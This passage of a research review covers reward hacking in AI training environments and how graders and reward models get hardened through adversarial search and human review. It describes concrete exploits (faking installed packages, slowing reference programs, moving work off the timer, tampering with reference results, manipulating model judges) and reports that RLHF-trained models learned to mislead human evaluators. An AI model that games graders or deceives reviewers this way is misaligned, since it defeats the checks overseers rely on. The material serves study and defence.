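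Some passing attempts might be honest solutions, so a language model sorted all 4,848 of them and labelled about three quarters as hacks. The researchers then checked the first 49 environments with a labelled hack and found no mistakes. Even if those 49 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6 per cent. In October, several of the same researchers reported 409 hackable environments among 1,860 tasks, or 22 per cent (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*). Both papers report the same 3,632 hacks, so the increase seems to come from counting environments differently rather than from new attacks.

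One task often had several unrelated weaknesses. An agent asked to set up a virtual display could pass by faking the installed packages, the running process or the program that reports the screen's resolution. Fixing one of these leaves the other two, so Zhong and colleagues repeated the search after every repair. Their loop uses three language-model agents:

1. The **hacker** receives the task, a working environment and an instruction to earn full reward without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read summaries of those that failed.
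2. The **fixer** receives the grader's code and a record of the successful exploit. It can edit the tests and the environment but not the task's instructions or the reference solution. If it thinks the hacker solved the task honestly, it can report that instead of writing a patch.
3. The **solver** attempts the task honestly under the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the program discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

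Before the loop starts, the solver gets four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude the task if all four fail. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

Zhong and colleagues made two additions. The first, used in the main version, lets the hacker read the grader's code for the first eight rounds. The policy that the grader will later score cannot read it. This access lets a weak hacker find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code. On one task, the reward was the ratio of a reference program's running time to the agent's. A hacker with the code raised the ratio by slowing the reference program, which a stronger model without the code did in none of 49 attempts. The second addition is a shared store of general repairs, so that a fix found on one task can protect others that use the same grading software.

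### How the hardened graders withstood other attackers

The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Zhong and colleagues tested the results with stronger models, which attacked either unaided or with a description of an exploit that others had published. The tasks came from KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench, which covers general command-line work.

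| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed the original grader | Passed the hardened grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided attack | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, unaided attack | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest work | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided attack | 39% | 17% |
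| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest work | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures are better than what the loop produced on its own. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard way of loading custom code, so the loop did not detect the problem when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The final grader rejected every honest solution by both test models. The researchers then showed the fixer a failing honest solution and asked it to relax the patch, which restored the 98 per cent without letting any of the test attacks succeed. If no agent in the loop solves the task in its own way, the loop can reach zero successful attacks by making the task impossible.

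The KernelBench test also covered only one task, although all 100 tasks in that part of the benchmark use the same grader. The attackers wrote their exploits once, and the researchers scored them against each version of the grader. This is a fair test against attackers who get no feedback, but it gives little evidence of how well the grader would resist attackers who can adapt.

The stopping rule was a poor indicator of safety. In a version without the grader's code or the shared repairs, the hacker gave up after two rounds, and the loop marked the KernelBench task as robust. But Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61 per cent of unaided attacks, the same rate as before the repairs.

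On Terminal Bench, some repairs were too narrow and others too strict. When the hacker could not read the grader, the success rate of published exploits rose from 52 to 56 per cent after hardening. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added machinery that those exploits could use. In another case, to stop agents from faking a sign that a statistical model had converged, the fixer added a check that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The check also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different objective.

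### Weaker attackers and stronger ones

Developers repair graders with the models available now, but the next model trained against those graders may be more capable. Zeng and colleagues studied this gap with a loop that makes three main changes to the earlier method. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened the graders for Terminal Bench, and three stronger models then attacked them.

They began by moving the grader into a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment. Only files on a list of expected outputs passed from the agent's container to the grader's, so the agent could no longer replace the tools the tests relied on. The fixer could shorten or extend this list as part of a patch. The hacker could read the current grader throughout the loop.

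Every patch had to pass three checks. First, a reviewing model rejected patches that removed real checks or changed what the task meant. The program then replayed a collection of honest solutions, all of which had to pass. Last, a solver that had seen neither the grader nor a reference solution attempted the task from scratch. On an image classification task, a patch passed all 11 replays but failed this last check because the new solution needed a file that the patch had removed from the list. The fixer added the file back.

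The next table gives the percentage of attempts that passed on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Each cell lists, in order, the results for the original grader, the isolated grader, and the grader after up to 15 rounds of repair.

| Model | Unaided attack | Given known exploits | Can read the grader | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 3.9 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
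| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 3.3 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |

Repairs driven by a weaker model helped against stronger ones, with almost no harm to honest work, but the graders were still not secure. When Claude Opus 5 could read the hardened grader, it found at least one working exploit on 72 per cent of the tasks, with three attempts at each.

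Isolation accounted for most of the protection against known exploits, which largely depend on tampering with software that the agent and the grader share. After isolation, attackers given those exploits did worse than attackers given none. Testing a grader with a list of past exploits can therefore make it look safer than it is.

More rounds helped, but later rounds helped less. When Claude Opus 5 had access to the grader, its attack success rate fell from 96 to 77 per cent in the first two rounds and from 67 to 63 per cent in the last five. When the researchers collected up to 15 exploits and made a single repair without the three checks, the rate was 72.5 per cent. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of repeated search.

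Removing the checks from the full loop lowered the attack rate slightly further, to 57.5 per cent, but acceptance of honest work fell to 71.2 per cent. Removing the hacker's access to the grader left the attack rate at 91.2 per cent. A weaker model seems to make up for its lack of skill in large part through that access.

Results on the other benchmarks were similar. On KernelBench, isolation and repair reduced the success rate of unaided attacks to between zero and 2 per cent, but attackers who could read the hardened grader still succeeded in 44 to 81 per cent of attempts. One KernelBench task went through five repairs. The hacker tampered with the reference's results and code, then computed correct answers only when the grader checked them, then reused a stored answer. The loop classified the task as robust after the fifth repair, but Claude Opus 5 found another exploit, which moved the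 work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and hack, so these rates do not describe benchmarks in general. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged which passes were hacks, including its own passes. More importantly, they did not train a policy against the hardened graders. A policy in training cannot read the grader, but it can make thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it may find exploits too rare to appear in three attempts.

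### An audit of code-training environments

Both studies used a model to decide whether a passing solution was a hack. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead ran each suspicious solution and compared its behaviour with a correct one's. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. An attacking model proposed code changes that passed a task's tests. A second model wrote a short program to call the code with 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both the proposed change and the project's real fix. A task counted as hackable if a passing change gave a different result from the real fix on any input.

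The share of tasks found to be hackable depended heavily on the attacking model. It was 22.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The June version of the audit had reported 28.6 per cent for the older model, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the only changes that passed were copies of the correct fix.

Two good fixes can treat an unusual input differently, so a difference in behaviour is not always an error. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent. The attacker also saw part of the correct fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. When Rajan withheld that part from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hackable share fell to 32 per cent, and about 31 per cent of the passing "exploits" were the correct fix. A search for minimal exploits may therefore return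 correct fixes, because the shortest change that passes the tests for a small bug may well be the right one.

Repairs were harder to get right than attacks. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but the correct fix failed 61.9 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result. In one run, a model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The November version of the audit keeps a test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong one fails. With that rule, it provides working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set.

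Such errors got into that training set even though its developers kept an agent's work only when the tests passed. Rajan ran 873 of the kept solutions that were not identical to the correct fix, and 19.4 per cent behaved differently from that fix on a case from the bug report. A model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes, and counts based on a second model's review range from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. In two other public sets the rates were 5.4 and 2.3 per cent. All these verdicts came from models, and Rajan makes no claim about how the bad examples affect training.

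### BenchJack and flaws in the design

Rajan's attacker had to fool the tests with a code change. Wang and colleagues' system, BenchJack, looks for weaknesses anywhere in the evaluation. Its coding agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, scans it for eight classes of flaw, and builds an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

The classes of flaw include an environment shared by the agent and grader, answers stored where the agent can read them, text that manipulates a model judge, and graders that trust files the agent could have written. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The percentage of tasks that can be hacked therefore means little unless we know how strong the attacker was, what it could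 read and which parts of the system it could interact with.

BenchJack can also alternate with an agent that writes patches. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the benchmarks had improved by more than half. Those four were designed with better isolation and stricter handling of the agent's output. After three rounds, fewer than 10 per cent of their tasks were hackable, and two of the benchmarks had none left. When the agent and the grader run in the same process, patches don't fix the underlying problem, so developers have to redesign the environment.

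Simple checks can find some grader flaws without an attacking agent. Wang and colleagues recommend submitting an empty answer to every task and investigating any task where it scores above zero. Rajan damaged correct scientific results in known ways, such as adding noise or changing their scale, and checked whether the graders rejected them. Five of 40 graders accepted results they should have rejected, and none of the attacking agents had found those weaknesses.

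### Asking a model to announce its exploits

An informal proposal uses a preliminary training run to search for exploits. The developer tells the model that the aim is to test the environment and asks it to use any unintended exploit it finds. Before each exploit, the model must write a fixed marker word and a short explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards the exploits that work, as it would in an ordinary run, but the developer can find them by searching the transcripts for the marker. People check whether each announced exploit is real and fix the environment. The run continues until no new exploits appear, and then the real training run starts with a normal prompt. The developer can also add a bonus reward for confirmed exploits and a small penalty for false alarms.

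The idea is that training will push the model towards exploits anyway, so the prompt should make it easy to learn an open version of that behaviour. This should work best when the model has to reason its way to the exploit. It is probably less suited to flattery, which may need no explicit reasoning, and a model that already flatters people before training may not learn any new exploit to disclose.

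There is little direct evidence that the method works. The researcher who proposed it reported that it worked in one environment but had barely been tested. Other experiments support parts of the idea. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to exploit a planted loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, so a short run can reveal an exploit. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters failed to produce hacking. If a preliminary run finds no exploits, the model may just have been too weak to find them.

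A model trained with permission to hack also won't necessarily hack in the real run. *Countdown-Code* (2026) told two models about a loophole during training, and they used it almost every time, but they almost stopped once the prompt no longer mentioned it. This result is reassuring about side effects, but the models did not have to discover the loophole or announce it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a training prompt that is closer to the proposal. It asks the model to hack so that developers can understand their environments better.

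The best test of the method would be to plant several loopholes and compare the exploits a model uses with those it announces. A preliminary run should resemble the real one as closely as possible, because the same starting model can develop very different hacking behaviour under different training settings (*SimHack*, 2026). A related proposal, *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, would have the model report a flawed task instead of exploiting it.

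### Where people still review

People review much less in these studies than they would under the 2018 proposal. Zhong and colleagues checked 49 environments. Rajan read the older attacker's passing changes and agreed with the automatic comparison about which ones matched the correct fix, but nobody read the stronger attacker's 179 differing changes. In the preliminary training run, people would confirm each type of exploit once rather than judge every response.

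Rajan reports that the team behind SWE-bench Pro V2, another set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. After this work, a model that made one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, so human repair had not removed the need for another search.

People are hardest to replace when the dispute is about what the task requires. One agent had to identify suspicious network requests by capturing traffic, but it read the addresses from the application's source code instead. Its report was correct, and the grader checked only the report. Whether this is a hack depends on whether the task's author wanted the addresses or a demonstration that the agent could capture traffic. Rajan also found 15 cases in which a model's fix followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did, so a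 comparison with the official fix would penalize the better answer. Another grader accepted a scientific map after Rajan had multiplied all its values by 1.34. To correct that grader, a specialist must decide how large an error is acceptable.

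## Human review of what the search finds

In the 2018 proposal, the user reviews each suspected failure before it enters the feedback dataset. Few cases need a person when a program can check whether the failure is real. With open-ended answers, the adversary turns up both bad responses that score well and cases in which the reward model was right, and someone has to separate them.

### What the reviewer decides

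Suppose the adversary returns three pairs of answers to the question "How long should I boil an egg?" The cases are invented.

| The reward model prefers | Over | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Thirty seconds, for a firm yolk" | "Ten minutes, for a firm yolk" | Real failure |
| "Ten minutes, for a firm yolk" | "Eleven minutes, for a firm yolk" | Defensible judgement |
| "Six minutes, for a runny yolk" | The same answer with a warning about runny yolks in pregnancy | Unclear |

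The developers add the first pair to the dataset with the reward model's preference reversed. They leave out the second or add it as a tie. How they handle the third depends on what they want from a short answer, so they should specify that in the labelling instructions and treat all such pairs the same way. If the form offers only "failure" and "not a failure", reviewers will decide for themselves, and some will decide differently from others.

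The reviewer also judges how serious a real failure is, meaning how much harm the response could do to someone who relied on it. This judgment doesn't include how easily a policy would reach the response, which software can estimate better from the extra reward and the response's probability under the reference model.

Last, the reviewer decides whether the failure is new. Wording alone is not a reliable way to tell, because "thirty seconds" for an egg and "two minutes" for a potato may both score well for the same reason, such as a confident tone. If the same edit lowers both scores, the failures probably share a cause.

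### A workable order

1. **Remove duplicates.** Software merges exact and near copies but keeps a count, since a policy may also find a failure easily if the adversary found it 300 times.
2. **Group by cause.** Shortening the cases first, for example by delta debugging, makes the common element easier to see.
3. **Label without knowing the source.** Reviewers see the two responses in random order, mixed with ordinary pairs and without scores. People who know that every case is a suspected failure may start to find fault with everything.
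4. **Judge some cases twice.** A second person labels every case that could do serious harm and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the first label.
5. **Settle disagreements.** A third person decides, and the developers amend the instructions if those caused the dispute. Cases that remain unclear stay out of the dataset.

Reviewers can judge severity and novelty after assigning the blind label, because those judgments require information that could bias it. Grouping cases saves work, but if a reviewer mislabels one case and software copies the verdict to 80 others, all 81 labels could be wrong. Reviewers should therefore check several cases from each large group.

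### The injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the best-documented test with people in the loop. The system it tests is meant to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any of the characters. A language model proposes sentences, and a classifier estimates the probability that each one introduces an injury. The system keeps sampling sentences until the classifier accepts one. A failure is a sentence that introduces an injury but that the classifier accepts.

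Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that realistic tasks are fuzzy, with no formal specification of what people want. Researchers might also be tempted to run an automatic check far more often than they could consult a person.

The labellers worked from a written definition. To count, an injury had to be new or worse than the prompt suggested, and at least as serious as a bruise or a cut. Labellers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" without knowing where a snippet came from, and "unsure" was treated as "yes" in training. Most training snippets had a single label. For the test data, two people labelled each snippet and a third resolved disagreements. The first two disagreed on 0.4 per cent of ordinary snippets and 10.2 per cent of adversarial ones, so high agreement on ordinary snippets is a poor guide to how reliably people judge adversarial ones.

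Ziegler and colleagues first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then ran three rounds of attack, labelling and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if its score was below 5 per cent and they believed it contained an injury. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and a program kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.

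In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets with a writing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors had to pick changes that fooled the classifier while keeping the injury in the snippet.

| Round | Snippets added to training | Labelled injurious |
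|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The right-hand column shows why review is necessary. Contractors submitted the handwritten stories as injuries, yet the labellers confirmed fewer than half.

Surge AI, which supplied contractors, found that the best had a creative writing background, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Euphemisms and double negatives failed, but metaphors such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood worked. So did saying that something had to happen to prevent an injury, and then that it had not happened.

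The main result was the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Minutes with the tool | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 (12–14) | 20 (16–24) |
| After all three rounds | 26 (24–29) | 44 (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the work an attacker had to do, with or without the tool. It did not measurably change performance on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 random snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two before the three rounds of training and two after. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18 per cent, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences too. Raters still liked the accepted sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

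In 2022, the researchers also tried to train a language model as the adversary by rewarding it for writing text on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often found harmless text that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its attacks lacked variety. Adv-RM later made a similar idea work.

### The team's reservations

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. One team member had needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 per cent.

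The contractors had rarely produced anything so blatant. They had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, which led them to borderline cases. In a typical one, a character who has just slit someone's throat remarks that a companion made it look easy the day before. The team concluded that it should have rewarded contractors for severity. Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad for testing, and that he would have preferred a narrower definition for testing than for training, to leave a safety margin.

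Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. Smaller batches with frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones. The doubled search time is therefore good evidence of protection against these contractors and their habits, but much weaker evidence of protection against other attackers.

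The classifier's task was also easier than a reward model's. It answers one yes-or-no question, and because missing an injury is much worse than rejecting a harmless sentence, its developers can have it reject anything doubtful. A reward model ranks answers on every quality at once, and marking down everything doubtful would teach a policy to avoid useful answers. Nobody trained the story generator against the classifier, either, whereas training a policy against it would have rewarded the policy for finding the remaining failures.

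The repeated grader repairs by Zeng and colleagues support the advice to retrain often. But models did the attacking and most of the reviewing in that work, so the injury project is still more informative about human reviewers.

### Choosing which failures matter

Reviewers can also work on groups of failures instead of single cases. In *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) trained an agent to find prompts on which the image generator Stable Diffusion does badly. The agent fills the gaps in a prompt with a personal attribute, a profession and a place, for instance a "unique" scientist in a corporate office. GPT-4o scores how poorly the picture fits the prompt, and the agent gets a higher reward for a worse fit.

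The results form a three-dimensional map in which each point is a combination of words, coloured by its average failure score and sized by how consistent that score was. A person clicks on points, looks at sample pictures and chooses which failures to fix, giving one to four pieces of feedback in all. The researchers then fine-tuned the generator on pictures from another model, DALL·E 3, half of men and half of women. The ratio of male to female pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16, and the number of pictures too ambiguous to classify by gender fell by 43 per cent.

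A little feedback was enough because the person only set priorities. GPT-4o had judged every picture during the search, so a failure it missed would not have been on the map for the person to choose. The learning algorithm also affected what the person saw. DQN used one combination 812 times, while PPO used none more than 26 times and gave a broader view of the failures. Sagar and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can make another more common, so the person may have to check the map again after each fix.

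The same approach would suit the first stage of reviewing reward-model failures. A specialist could look at a few examples from each group and decide which groups deserve careful labelling. The individual pairs would still need their own labels.

### How many wrong labels enter the data

Suppose a search returns 1,000 distinct candidates, of which 600 are real failures, about the same share as in the last round of the injury project. A reviewer judges each one, wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of the real failures and wrongly accepting 10 per cent of the other candidates. Only accepted cases enter the dataset, with the reward model's preference reversed.

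The reviewer accepts 540 of the 600 real failures and 40 of the 400 other cases. The dataset gains 580 labels, and 40 of them, or 6.9 per cent, are wrong. In general,

share of wrong labels = (1 − p)·f / [(1 − p)·f + p·(1 − m)]

where p is the share of candidates that are real failures, m the share of real failures that the reviewer misses, and f the share of other cases that the reviewer accepts. The next table varies p and adds two ways of using more reviewers, on the assumption that their errors are independent. Each cell gives the labels added and, in brackets, how many are wrong.

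| Real failures in 1,000 | One reviewer | Two who must both accept | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 580 (40) | 490 (4) | 594 (11) |
| 300 | 340 (70) | 250 (7) | 311 (20) |
| 100 | 180 (90) | 90 (9) | 122 (25) |

With the same reviewer, the share of wrong labels rises from 7 to 50 per cent as real failures become rarer. Real failures could well become rarer over several rounds, as the reward model improves and the adversary returns more borderline cases. Requiring two reviewers to accept each case removes most of the wrong labels but loses 19 per cent of the real failures. A majority of three keeps 97 per cent of the real failures, and the third reviewer needs to look only at the 180 or so cases on which the first two disagree. If candidates are plentiful, I would require two reviewers to accept each case, because the search will probably find a lost failure again, while a wrong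 label is hard to find later.

Disagreements between reviewers give a rough estimate of their error rate. If two reviewers each err independently at rate e, they disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of cases, so the 10.2 per cent disagreement in the injury project implies an error rate of about 5 per cent. This estimate misses any error that both reviewers make, so it helps to mix in cases with known answers. Fifty such cases are too few for a precise figure, since five mistakes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 22 per cent.

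Wrong labels do the most damage on close calls. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human preference pairs after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10 per cent at random reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Reviewers are also most likely to err on close calls, so 40 wrong labels from an adversarial search could do more damage than 40 random ones.

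### Answers that persuade the reviewer

The worked example assumed equal error rates in both directions. But an adversary selects answers that get high scores from a model trained on human judgements, and some of them will impress people too. A reviewer who is fooled by such an answer agrees with the reward model's score and discards a real failure.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect without a deliberate adversary. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems, using ordinary reinforcement learning against imperfect rewards. People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer.

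| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. On the questions, they had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong option. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not careless.

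If reviewers in the worked example missed 65 per cent of the 600 real failures, the dataset would gain only 210 of them, along with the 40 wrong labels. The missed failures would be the persuasive ones, so retraining would mostly correct faults that people can already see. A second reviewer would help little, because the same invented statistic may convince both.

The time limit partly explains those error rates. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes. Reviewers of suspected failures have far fewer cases, so they can spend longer on each, look up quotations and run code. If they still can't verify an answer, "unclear" is a better label than a guess.

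Asking reviewers to explain their choice is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then justify the choice on a second page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate", though it described Lucifer as a planet.

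The experiment shows that a plausible explanation does not prove that the system recorded the right label, though it does not show that the original choices were wrong. Keeping both responses on the screen should help, as should a second judgement from someone who has seen neither the first label nor its explanation. Labels can also go wrong after review. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

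### When a model can replace the reviewer

Ziegler argued against automatic review to Filan, saying that a model that could tell whether an adversarial story contained an injury should have been the classifier in the first place. This argument is strong when both models have the same abilities and information, but weaker when the reviewing model can take longer, run code or consult sources. Such a model may be too slow to score every attempt in training but still practical for reviewing a few thousand suspected failures.

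The comparison model from an Adv-RM search cannot review the candidates, because the search selected every one of them for that model's low rating. An independent model may instead reject real failures, like the judge that confirmed far fewer of Adv-RM's attacks than people did.

Developers can test a proposed replacement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical procedure that requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their version works as follows:

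1. Collect at least three human labels and one model label for each of about 100 items.
2. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. Measure how well the human labels agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
3. Replace one human label per item with the model's label and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The model passes if agreement stays within a small margin of the human level in at least 95 per cent of the samples.

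The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, with an adjustment for larger panels. If agreement among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so agreement has to stay above about 0.56 when the model is included.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35 per cent. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 47 per cent. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of review doesn't mean the model will pass on another.

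The test measures agreement, not correctness, so the model passes if a persuasive answer fools both it and all three people. The 100 items should also come from what the current adversary finds, because a model may judge ordinary answers well but these badly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) illustrates that last problem. It compares four safety classifiers with human labels on responses that attackers had elicited from language models. On average, the classifiers were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, although earlier tests on more ordinary material had found high agreement with people. Some attacks appeared to succeed mainly because they produced so many responses that the classifier mistook a harmless one for a harmful one.

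The human labels covered only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, so the result understates how well the classifiers do on ordinary traffic. The result is still a reason for caution here, because a failure search also passes on only cases that a model has already misjudged. The four classifiers are several years older than current models, which may do better.

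A tested model can reasonably handle the clear cases while people review the severe and doubtful ones. People should also check random samples of the model's acceptances and rejections. The sample of rejections matters more because it will contain the persuasive failures. If 100 random rejections contain no real failure, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all rejections were mistakes.

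### AI help for a human reviewer

A model can also assist a person who keeps the final decision. Wen and colleagues listed four ways it can help: splitting a task into parts, writing tests, criticising an answer, and debating the answer with another model. They noted that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where reviewers need help most. They also tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the models in their study, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

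Until critics have passed a test on persuasive failures, the safest help they can give is evidence the reviewer can check, such as an input that crashes the program or the line in the passage that contradicts the answer. The differences in behaviour that Rajan's audit recorded are evidence of this kind. A general remark that an answer "seems unreliable" gives the reviewer another opinion to trust or distrust.

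The reviewer should record a verdict before reading the criticism and another afterwards. Comparing the two verdicts on cases with known answers shows whether the critic corrects more of the reviewer's mistakes than it causes.

Human reviewers can also influence a model judge. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses and then pressed them to change their choice. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. A reviewer who argues with a model judge will therefore usually change its verdict, whether or not the reviewer is right. The model should give its verdict in a fresh conversation that contains no human opinion.

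## Adding failures to the feedback data and retraining

After review, the developers have a set of confirmed failures and a note on what is wrong with each. A reward model's training loss compares two responses, so someone has to pair each failure with a second response before adding it to the feedback dataset. The choice of second response largely determines what the reward model learns.

### The other half of the pair

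The shortened answer about rice left out overnight was "Yes, it is safe to eat. Food safety experts agree." It scored 2.3, and the sentence about experts contributed 1.4 of those points. It could be paired with any of three other answers, and the reward model would learn something different from each pairing.

| Partner | Label | What differs | What the reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, throw it away." | Partner is better | The advice and the claim about experts | The advice is bad, or mentioning experts is bad |
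| "No, throw it away. Food safety experts agree." | Partner is better | Only the advice | The advice is bad |
| "Yes, it is safe to eat." | Tie | Only the claim about experts | The claim adds nothing |

The first pair is the easiest to make, but the reward model can fit it by marking down every answer that mentions experts. The second avoids this but doesn't remove the unearned 1.4 points. The third removes them, because training on a tie pulls the two scores together, but it teaches the reward model nothing about rice. Adding both the second and third pairs addresses the whole fault. Such pairs are easy to write from a minimal failure because the reviewer already knows which words matter.

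The reward model can also fit the new pairs by recognising each writer's style if the adversary wrote every rejected response and a different model wrote every preferred one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) took both responses in each pair from policy training runs. The policy acted as a counsellor, and they had a list of bad habits that its reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. For each prompt, the preferred response had none of these habits and a score in the top quarter, while the rejected response had at least one habit.

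A good response that scores too low becomes the preferred response in a preference pair, with a worse response that outscored it as the rejected one.

### How many pairs to add

A simplified calculation shows what the number depends on. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of the original dataset, exactly one response claims that experts agree, and people preferred that response in 800 of them. If nothing else distinguished the responses, Bradley–Terry training would give the claim a weight of ln(800/200), or about 1.4 points. After adding k pairs in which the response with the claim loses, the weight becomes

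ln[800 / (200 + k)]

| Pairs added | Weight of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.34 |
| 200 | 0.69 |
| 600 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −1.01 |

Adding ten pairs changes almost nothing, while adding 2,000 turns the bonus into a penalty, so sound answers lose a point for citing real experts. A neural network may need fewer pairs because it can learn to reward the claim only when it accompanies good advice. But the calculation suggests that the right number depends on how strongly the existing data support the fault, not on how often the adversary found it.

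The number of pairs added varies widely between papers. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 per round, while Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 to an original 30,000, making up a third of the final dataset. *RRM* (2024), which mixes in responses from other prompts, can make the dataset several times larger. To limit this growth, it keeps an added pair only if the current reward model's predicted preference probability is off by at least 0.2. For example, it leaves out a pair if the right answer is certain and the model already gives it a probability of 0.85, since the error is only 0.15.

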